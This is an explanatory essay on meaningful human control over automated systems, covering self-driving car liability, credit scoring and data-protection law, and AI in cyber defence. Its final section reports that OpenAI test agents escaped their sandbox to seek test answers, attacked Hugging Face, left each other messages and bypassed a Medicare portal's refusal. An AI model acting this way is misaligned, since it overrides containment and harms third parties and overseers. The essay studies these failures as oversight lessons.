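A civil jury can divide the blame for a crash. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, made up of about $43 million of the $129 million or so in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver alone and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

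The scale of reasons explains why both sides had a point. The car responded to the driver's nearest input, the pressure on the pedal, and Tesla could fairly say that no system should casually ignore its driver. But he plainly didn't intend to drive through a junction into a parked car. A car following Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule would have braked, just as Lucy's car swerved. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. If so, Tesla contributed to the inattention it later blamed.

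The jury applied product liability law and did not rule on whether the car was under meaningful human control. Still, its verdict fits the tracing condition better than the outcome in Tempe does. A driver can be mostly to blame for looking away while the company is also responsible for a design that made it easy and deadly to do so.

### What drivers notice

Court cases cover only drivers who crashed, but Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, studied people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a level 2 system despite its name. They drew on interviews with 103 users and analysed 99 of them. They used a keyword search to find passages that mentioned braking, accelerating, or changing or keeping lanes close to a word about safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

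Adding up their counts for the four driving tasks gives 125 mentions.

| What the driver reported | The car did what the driver wanted | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted. But in 13 of the 50 mentions of safety where the car didn't do what the driver wanted, the driver felt safe anyway. Some had a good reason, such as one who kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car's choice was better than their own, including one who was impressed when it chose a lane that only later turned out to be faster.

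The first of these drivers had a way to intervene, while the second was mostly just confident. A survey only of whether people felt safe would miss this difference. The study is also limited because it counts mentions rather than drivers, recruited through social media, and considers only the driver's reasons. A cyclist the car passed too closely might have described the same manoeuvre very differently.

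George and colleagues compared what drivers felt with what they did. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car kept a steady 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, it failed to recognise one motorcyclist and, without warning, steered towards a collision that only the participant could prevent.

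Each participant drove one run by hand and four with each of two ways of dividing the steering between the person and the software. Under shared control, both applied force to the wheel continuously. Under traded control, the software stopped steering once the person pushed hard enough and resumed after the person relaxed. After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

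Drivers reacted to the failure about 1.3 standard deviations faster under shared control and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, which was one of the links the researchers had predicted. Consistent with this, drivers said afterwards that they disliked a wheel that resisted them but welcomed gentle guidance towards where they already wanted to go.

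Contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, people who reacted more slowly felt more in control. Perhaps people who felt comfortable saw less need to hurry. Whatever the reason, a driver's sense of control does not reliably indicate how soon that driver will act.

George and colleagues present the study as a trial of their method and don't claim that its results hold for drivers in general. The participants were young members of one university's community, and the steering systems were deliberately simple. The researchers had also warned them that the automation might cause collisions. Someone whose car has driven faultlessly for six months has had no such warning and would probably do worse.

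### Scoring a car's choices

A different approach is to test the car's decisions directly. Two studies from Delft share one awkward case, which comes from a video of a Tesla. The car follows a slow cyclist on a road with double solid lines, which forbid overtaking, although the opposite lane is empty. Staying behind is legal, but it delays the driver and makes the cyclist uneasy. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned this conflict into a formula. In simplified form:

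score = B × (w₁P + w₂D + w₃C)

P, D and C are scores from 0 to 1 for how well a manoeuvre satisfies a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. B is a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become more unequal and falls to zero if any weight is zero.

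With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest of four options, and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker more weight reversed this. As an invented example, suppose overtaking scores 0.7 for the policymaker, 1 for the driver and 0.8 for the cyclist, while staying behind scores 1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, overtaking wins by 0.83 to 0.63. If the policymaker gets 0.8 of the weight and the others 0.1 each, staying behind wins by 0.89 to 0.74.

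Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't determine which weights are right. The balance factor helps less than it seems to, because it multiplies every option's score by the same number. It can mark a set of weights as unfair, but it can't change which manoeuvre is chosen unless it reduces every score to zero.

The measure of legality is also very forgiving. A car 3.5 metres on the wrong side of the line still gets a score of about 0.5 for the policymaker at that moment, and the method averages this score over the whole manoeuvre. A police officer would probably judge only whether the car had crossed the line. The method's main advantage is openness, because a company that used it would have to write down how much it values a cyclist's comfort, and a regulator could object.

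Newer driving software may have no such formula to inspect. Some researchers use models that take in pictures and text and produce a decision with an explanation, but the explanation may be made up afterwards. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether giving a model human reasons changes its decisions. They gave three versions of GPT-4.1 the cyclist scene, with and without a list of 13 considerations such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness. Most of the experts they had consulted favoured overtaking.

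Without the list, every version stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. With it, the largest version overtook in 20 runs, and in all 30 when the researchers also told it to reason step by step. The smallest version overtook in at most 11 runs. So the list affected the larger models' decisions.

The next test, with a car approaching in the opposite lane, gave less reassuring results. The model sensibly overtook more often when the oncoming car was farther away. In a statistical model of the results, the predicted chance of overtaking was 12% at the smallest gap and 74% at the largest. But telling the model that a passenger was in a hurry made overtaking less likely. The length of the explanation mattered even more. In one comparison, the model overtook in 93% of runs when its explanation had no length limit and in none when the researchers asked for a few sentences.

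A car that overtakes because its explanation is longer is not responding to a reason that any driver, cyclist or legislator has. This is a serious failure under the tracking condition, although Suryana and colleagues emphasise that the model responds to context. The long answers also took almost 20 seconds on average, and the traffic would have changed completely by then. The researchers did not test newer models, which may be faster and more consistent, but the same method would show whether they are.

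### If removing the driver saves lives

The most serious objection to requiring human control of cars is that humans drive badly. They drive drunk, tired and distracted, so keeping them in charge might lead to deaths that automation would have prevented.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. By the end of January 2025, the taxis had covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. They had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% lower, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common for the taxis.

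The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but the crash reports come from a federal database that others can check. The comparison with humans is less certain, because people don't report every minor crash and the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. The results also cover only one company's cars in a few mostly sunny cities.

The automated taxis' 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused fewer than one over that distance, and even a record of no deaths would prove little. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and the injury data strongly favour the automated taxis. It would be perverse to insist on a human at the wheel of these taxis because someone must be in control.

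Meaningful human control doesn't require a driver to supervise the car. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, a car that reliably takes people where they want to go without hurting anyone is under better control than one whose driver is texting. The crash data are evidence against making a driver supervise, especially at level 2, where supervision works badly. They don't show that a car can do without people who understand it, stop it from operating in places it can't handle and answer for its mistakes, and Waymo's results depend on such people.

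### Companies, remote staff and regulators

The company has the most influence over a driverless car. It decides where the car operates, when it needs an update and which risks are acceptable. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the example of updating a car to be more cautious, with a low top speed and more distance from other vehicles. Such a decision, good or bad, affects every journey the fleet makes afterwards, which is more journeys than any single driver could affect.

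Remote staff are closer to the individual journey. At Waymo, they usually respond to requests for information from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This works when a car has stopped at a confusing roadworks sign, but not when it has one second to avoid a pedestrian, so remote staff can't replace good automation in an emergency.

Remote staff can also be overwhelmed. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some of the cars blocked the streets. Suppose 20 people look after 1,000 cars and each request takes a minute to answer. The wait is short if the requests are spread out, but if every car sends one at once, the last car waits 50 minutes for an answer. A company that counts remote staff as part of its human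 control should have to show how they would handle the largest surge in requests it could face.

Regulators can withdraw a car from the road, but only if they learn what happened. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe, and dragged her about six metres, which made her injuries worse. Cruise did not properly tell the authorities about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits that month. The company later admitted filing a false report.

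The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns these roles by law. Under the Act, a car drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The Act thus begins where live supervision ends, and it divides what remains among several parties:

- An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer, answers for how the car drives.
- A user-in-charge sits in the car and must respond to a takeover request. This person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
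- A licensed operator oversees journeys in cars that have no user-in-charge.
- The government authorises cars, investigates incidents and can impose fines or suspend an authorisation.

Automated cars must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and it restricts marketing that makes a car sound more automated than it is. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

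The Act addresses the complaint about Tempe fairly well. A company can't leave a hazard in its software and rely on a bored operator to compensate for it, because a car that needs such an operator isn't legally self-driving. But the Act would not have changed much in Key Largo, since the driver of a level 2 car remains fully responsible for driving.

UN rules concentrate on the vehicle. Regulation 157 sets out what an automated lane-keeping system must do before manufacturers can sell it, but UNECE notes that other rules in each country govern the conduct of drivers. A broader draft regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, would require manufacturers to present a documented case that their cars are safe and to keep monitoring them on the road. A driver who crosses a border may therefore have different duties in each country, even if the car meets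 the same technical standard in both.

### Can programmers be criminally liable?

Fines and permit suspensions apply to companies. Prosecuting an individual programmer is much harder, because a court must connect that person's work to a death that may happen years later and far away. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* argues that this is possible in principle and explains how.

Courts usually start by asking whether the death would have happened without the accused person's conduct. For a self-driving car, that test includes far too many people, even everyone who labelled a training image. The study therefore adds two conditions. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job.

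Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, someone who consciously disregards a substantial risk of causing death may be guilty of manslaughter. Someone who was unaware of the risk but should have noticed it may be guilty of negligent homicide. A programmer who knowingly releases dangerous code could be guilty of manslaughter, and one who releases it through carelessness could be guilty of negligent homicide.

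A badly designed algorithm is the clearest case of a risk within a programmer's control. The programmer probably has no control over mistakes in data that other people labelled, a pedestrian who slips into the road, or faults in communication between vehicles. A hacker's attack may be within the programmer's control or outside it, depending on whether the programmer should have foreseen and guarded against it. The study is too lenient about mislabelled data, because experienced developers know that labels contain errors and can test for them.

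It also excludes dashboard and warning design from a programmer's duties. If a confusing display stopped the driver from reacting, the driver might be excused, and the programmer would not be liable either. Somebody else in the company presumably designed the display, so the tracing condition may still lead to a person, but prosecutors would have to identify that person.

The one-second delay in the Tempe car was deliberate, and someone at Uber must have realised that the car would sometimes fail to brake in time. A defence lawyer would reply that the operator was there to step in and that her failure to do so broke the chain of causation. That reply is weaker if the company knew that people lose concentration when they have nothing to do, since a foreseeable failure does not necessarily break the chain. Even so, a prosecutor would have to establish who chose the delay, what that person knew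 and whether a manager had overruled them.

The British offence of withholding safety information avoids part of this problem. A prosecutor has to show only that the company withheld or falsified information it had to disclose, not that one engineer's line of code killed someone. Managers can also be liable under the Act. The offence covers fewer kinds of wrongdoing than a homicide charge, and it would not punish an honest company for careless programming. But it gives the people who know most about a car a personal reason to report safety problems to the regulator before the car kills someone.

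## Applying the requirement to decisions made from personal data

Investigators can usually work out where and when a car went wrong, but a loan applicant may never learn that software produced the refusal, or where the software's data came from. Applying meaningful human control to such decisions involves two separate demands.

Applied to personal data, the requirement can mean that a person should make or review decisions that software computes from someone's data. This resembles a weapon operator's control and raises the same question of whether the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change the result. The requirement can also mean that people should control what systems collect and infer about them, an idea with no counterpart in the weapons doctrine.

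A bank can meet either demand without the other. It might have an official study every application carefully but use data that applicants never knew it had, or it might ask permission for every item of data and then leave the decision entirely to software.

### Token reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, addresses the first demand. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

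The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, including letting the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve" on every decision. European data protection authorities tried to close it with guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The reviewer needs the competence and authority to override the software and should consider all the relevant information. The hypothetical button-presser described by Article 36 would not meet this standard either.

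### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay a loan from how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

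The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold. There must be a decision, and the judges thought this term broad enough to include a calculated probability. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score met this condition. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. On this condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score counts as a decision, even though the lender formally decides on the loan later.

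The judges also had a practical reason for counting the score itself as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Each company could say the other was responsible, much as in the responsibility gaps that the tracing condition is meant to prevent.

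It is sensible to identify the decision by what determines the outcome rather than by who signs the letter. By the same reasoning, a list of targets that reviewers almost always approve would itself be the decision.

But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The judges gave no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores surely meets it, but one that refuses 60 might not. Even with 97 refusals, an official could have studied each file and independently reached the same conclusion, so a court would have to examine how the bank's staff work.

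The CJEU's ruling doesn't ban credit scores. The Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law contains a valid exception to the prohibition on automated decision-making, as National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* explains. Where the safeguards apply to the credit agency, its staff can correct a score but can't grant the loan.

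### "Meaningful" in British law

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act's rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations can now automate most of the significant decisions they make about people if they inform them and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The main remaining restriction covers sensitive data, such as information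 about health or ethnic origin.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to this in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, warning that people would lose the right to meaningful human involvement in all other significant decisions. The complaint seems fair. The new definition is clearer than the old wording, but for most decisions it only determines when the safeguards apply, and an application may be refused before any human considers it.

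Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement. The standard is lower still for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody ever uses that opportunity.

Employers often seem unaware that their software is making decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many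 had described their tools as decision support.

The ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) notes that lawyers then expected a statutory code of practice later in the year.

### Two people for a face

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

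For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. Both would then accept only 4%, but the figure would stay at 20% if the second reviewer simply trusted the first. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

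The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

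Checking compliance will be harder than writing the rule. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether people press it at the right time requires planting mistakes for them to catch, as with target reviewers.

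### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three groups and found fault with all of them.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the limits |
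| Human discretion | 14 | People often follow bad advice and override good advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

His evidence comes from other researchers' studies. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. At that rate, if 10 of 50 matches were correct, officers would accept 30, and at least 20 of those would be wrong.

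American judges frequently override software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. Explaining the software's recommendations doesn't reliably improve oversight either, since some studies found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

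Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet no front-line reviewer could correct the decision to use a system that the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

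These reviewers may have lacked the right conditions. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". Some evidence suggests that better conditions help. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The 2026 experiment at the US Military Academy also suggests that training can reduce automation bias, though its participants were not deciding welfare claims.

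Green answers that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that many officials already have the authority to override software but use it badly. This is a good argument against relying on authority alone, but a weaker one against changing how the review works. Green himself considers it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion.

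This takes time, but not always a prohibitive amount. If officials spent ten minutes on each of the 120,000 decisions that Finland's tax administration automated every year, they would need 20,000 hours a year, or about a dozen full-time staff.

An appeal can also bring in facts that the software never had, such as that a debt belonged to someone else with the same name. Green's evidence that people are bad at judging predictions matters less here, because the reviewer has something new to consider. But he rightly objects that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them don't know how to appeal or can't afford to.

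Green proposes that agencies show publicly, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to approve it. This would probably prevent more harm than having better reviewers, since the safest response to a system that is usually wrong is not to use it. Individual review would still have a use, because even a good system makes mistakes about particular people.

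### The camera at the door

The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted to see her data and have some of it erased, which is closer to the second demand. She had not asked for a human to reconsider her loan.

*Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) applies the tracking and tracing conditions to devices that collect data in people's homes. Its main case is John Baker Orange, an Alabama man who bought an internet-connected Ring camera in July 2019. A stranger gained access to the camera and spoke through it to his children, who were playing basketball outside. Orange sued, saying that Ring had neither required a second login step nor pushed customers to choose strong passwords. Ring said it had no evidence that anyone had broken into its own systems.

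The tracing condition seems not to be met, because Orange apparently didn't understand that strangers could access the camera, and the company did too little to tell him. Umbrello also finds that the tracking condition fails, because the camera served Orange's wish for a convenient way to watch his house but worked against his wish to keep his family safe.

Umbrello proposes identifying the values of everyone a device affects and turning them into technical requirements, such as a prompt during installation to switch on the second login step. He doesn't think users need to direct everything a device does. In his invented example, a home assistant orders three times the usual amount of broccoli for its owner, Mary, perhaps because she logged a new diet in her fitness app. The order could fit her wish to eat better, and she would have more control if the assistant explained the order.

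This account explains quite well how people can control what devices do, but it deals less well with the personal data devices collect. The assistant can respond to Mary's diet only because it reads her fitness app, and it would respond better if it also had her medical records. The tracking condition therefore gives designers a reason to collect more data, while someone worried about privacy wants them to collect less. Umbrello recognises a tension between useful recommendations and data privacy, but he leaves open whose reasons should come first. He also acknowledges that his argument is conceptual and needs real case studies.

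Visitors have even less control. Umbrello's list of intentions includes switching off the security cameras for a guest, but the owner decides whether to do so, and a guest who doesn't know about the cameras can't ask for them to be switched off.

### Consent that outlives its purpose

For personal data, an operator's distance from a strike roughly corresponds to the number of organisations between a person and whoever uses their data. The strike area corresponds to the range of decisions the data can influence, and the delay before a strike corresponds to the time between the person's last choice about the data and its use. A shopper who joins a supermarket's loyalty scheme in 2020 might find in 2026 that an insurer's software has used records of their purchases to set a price.

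Personal data can also become outdated. Suppose a person's circumstances change in an important way at random, once every four years on average. The chance that nothing has changed after t years is e^(−t/4), which is about 78% after one year and 22% after six. A conscientious reviewer who trusts a six-year-old file would therefore usually be judging someone whose circumstances have changed.

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, not to reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and to keep it up to date where necessary. These rules partly serve the same purpose as requiring a new human judgement for each attack in war. The UK has loosened the rule on reuse, which gives organisations "significantly more latitude to repurpose personal data for AI training and development", according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the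 UK (Part I)*.

Asking for consent at every new use would shorten the delay, but people who are constantly asked will click "agree" without reading the requests. It would be better for consent to expire after a fixed period, with a new request only when the purpose changes substantially.

Even perfect consent would not give people control over everything a system infers about them. SCHUFA's predictions about an applicant depend on how other people with similar characteristics behaved, and the applicant can't withdraw those people's data. Only general rules about which inferences organisations may use can deal with this problem. German law, for example, already forbids credit scores based exclusively on people's addresses.

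## Applying the requirement to computer security and policing

Timely human action is harder in computer security than in lending or recruitment. An attack on a network may have done its damage before anyone reads the first alert, while a loan application can wait for a reviewer. In policing, an officer is usually on the scene, but the law gives police officers much less freedom to kill than it gives soldiers.

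Remoteness, one of the three gaps between a person and a strike, hardly matters in a cyberattack, because software can reach a server on another continent about as easily as one in the next room. The strike area becomes the set of machines that the software can reach and change. A program with an administrator's password for a whole company has a very large strike area, even if all the company's computers are in one building. The delay between the last human decision and the effect still matters, but even a few minutes gives software time to do a great deal.

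### Defence, counterattack and attack

A person can control cyber software by approving its actions, by setting limits beforehand, or by keeping the power to stop and undo what it does. How well each works depends on whose machines the software affects.

| Operation | Approval | Preset limits | Halting and reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence inside one's own network | Only for drastic steps, such as wiping a server | Which machines and accounts the software may touch | Usually easy, because the owner has access to everything |
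| Response that reaches other people's systems | Before each response | A confirmed source and a narrow effect | Uncertain, because the machines belong to someone else |
| Autonomous attack | For each target | Type of target, spread and expiry date | Often impossible after release |

Software that defends its owner's network might disconnect an infected laptop or cancel a stolen password. A hospital could let it disconnect office laptops but not the machines that monitor patients. If the software makes a mistake, the harm falls mostly on the organisation that chose to use it, which can correct the mistake.

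A response that reaches someone else's system is riskier because attackers often work through innocent people's machines. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself.) OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had relayed their activity through one outside account and stored data in another. Software that automatically counterattacked either account would have hit a bystander.

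International law allows a state to take countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, against a state that has wronged it. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether software that acts without real-time human intervention can lawfully respond in this way. A countermeasure must be proportionate, aimed at the responsible state and, as far as possible, reversible. Software may trace an attack to a particular machine, but establishing that a government was behind it usually takes other intelligence and a political judgement. Companies have no right to take countermeasures, and in many countries they commit a crime if they break into an attacker's computer.

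The best-known autonomous attack is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2009. Its makers designed it to do damage only where it found particular industrial software, and gave it an expiry date of 24 June 2012. Boulanin and colleagues recommend the same kinds of limits for weapons, and in Stuxnet they probably prevented a lot of harm. But Stuxnet also copied itself onto many computers outside the plant. Its makers could not easily have stopped it on a network with no internet connection, and stopping it would not have repaired the centrifuges it had already damaged.

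*Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, treats autonomous cyber programs as tools that people use. This sensibly keeps responsibility with those people, but it doesn't establish that they can foresee what a program will do, which is harder on networks that serve both civilians and armed forces. A commander who releases such a program in wartime should therefore approve each target shortly beforehand, with up-to-date knowledge of what else depends on that target.

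### The case for speed

A defender who waits for approval may lose. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked the company moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and that the log of their actions contains more than 17,000 events. That is about 180 every half hour if they were spread evenly over two days. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the intrusion from everyday noise and then to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

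Asking people to approve defensive actions more quickly is not a promising alternative. When Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed security analysts for a 2022 study, the analysts described large numbers of false alarms, many set off by real but innocent activity. An analyst who has already dismissed many such alarms that morning is in a poor position to judge the next one.

The best reply to the case for speed is that software may take reversible actions by itself, while irreversible ones need a person's approval. Some invented numbers show why this is a sensible place to draw the line. Suppose that waiting for approval during a real intrusion costs a company 500 hours of repair work, and that disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs one hour. If p is the chance that an alert is real, and acting at once prevents the damage, then acting at once is better on average when:

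p × 500 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true if p is greater than about 0.2%, so the software should disconnect the laptop even if nearly all alerts are false. Now suppose the software responds by wiping a server, and doing this by mistake wastes 10,000 hours. The 1 on the right becomes 10,000, and p must be greater than about 95%. Few alerts are that reliable, so a person should check first.

Reversibility is a matter of degree, though. An administrator can reconnect a hospital's network after an hour, but can't reverse the effects of treatment that a patient missed during that hour. A thousand reversible actions taken at once can also do more harm than a single irreversible one. So the software needs both a list of permitted actions and a limit on how much it may do before a person reviews it.

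Even a refusal can do damage if nobody can overrule it in time. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had the expertise and hardware to switch to a model that ran on its own computers, but a small firm without them might have lost days.

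### Nine days and eight weeks

The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They escaped the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in and went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the server break-in to 11 and 12 July. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI linked the attack to its agents the next day. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it publicly.

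The other incident began earlier and took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had refused the agent some information and the agent got around the refusal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor.

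Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

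| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First warning signs inside OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face | About six weeks |
| Start of that attack to OpenAI identifying its agents | 9 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email to Australia | At least 29 days |

The software's speed cannot explain intervals this long. A person could not have blocked each of the agents' actions, but someone could have stopped the tests at any time in the six weeks after the first warning.

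Of the four elements of meaningful human control, predictable and reliable technology was clearly not met, since OpenAI didn't expect its agents to behave this way. It is less clear whether transparency failed, because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning but OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software after studying the incident.

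The requirement for accurate information also wasn't met, and this was probably the most important failure. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and found signs that agents were leaving each other messages. The people who led the response to a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant these observations were. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits and the commanders accept responsibility, but nobody does both.

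Without that information, nobody at OpenAI took timely action. Hugging Face intervened in its own defence, but the Australian government seems to have noticed nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

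Accountability was somewhat better. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, and Kwon apologised to the Australian public in person. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. That is a poor reason for a month's silence, because the agency could have used even partial information to check its own systems.

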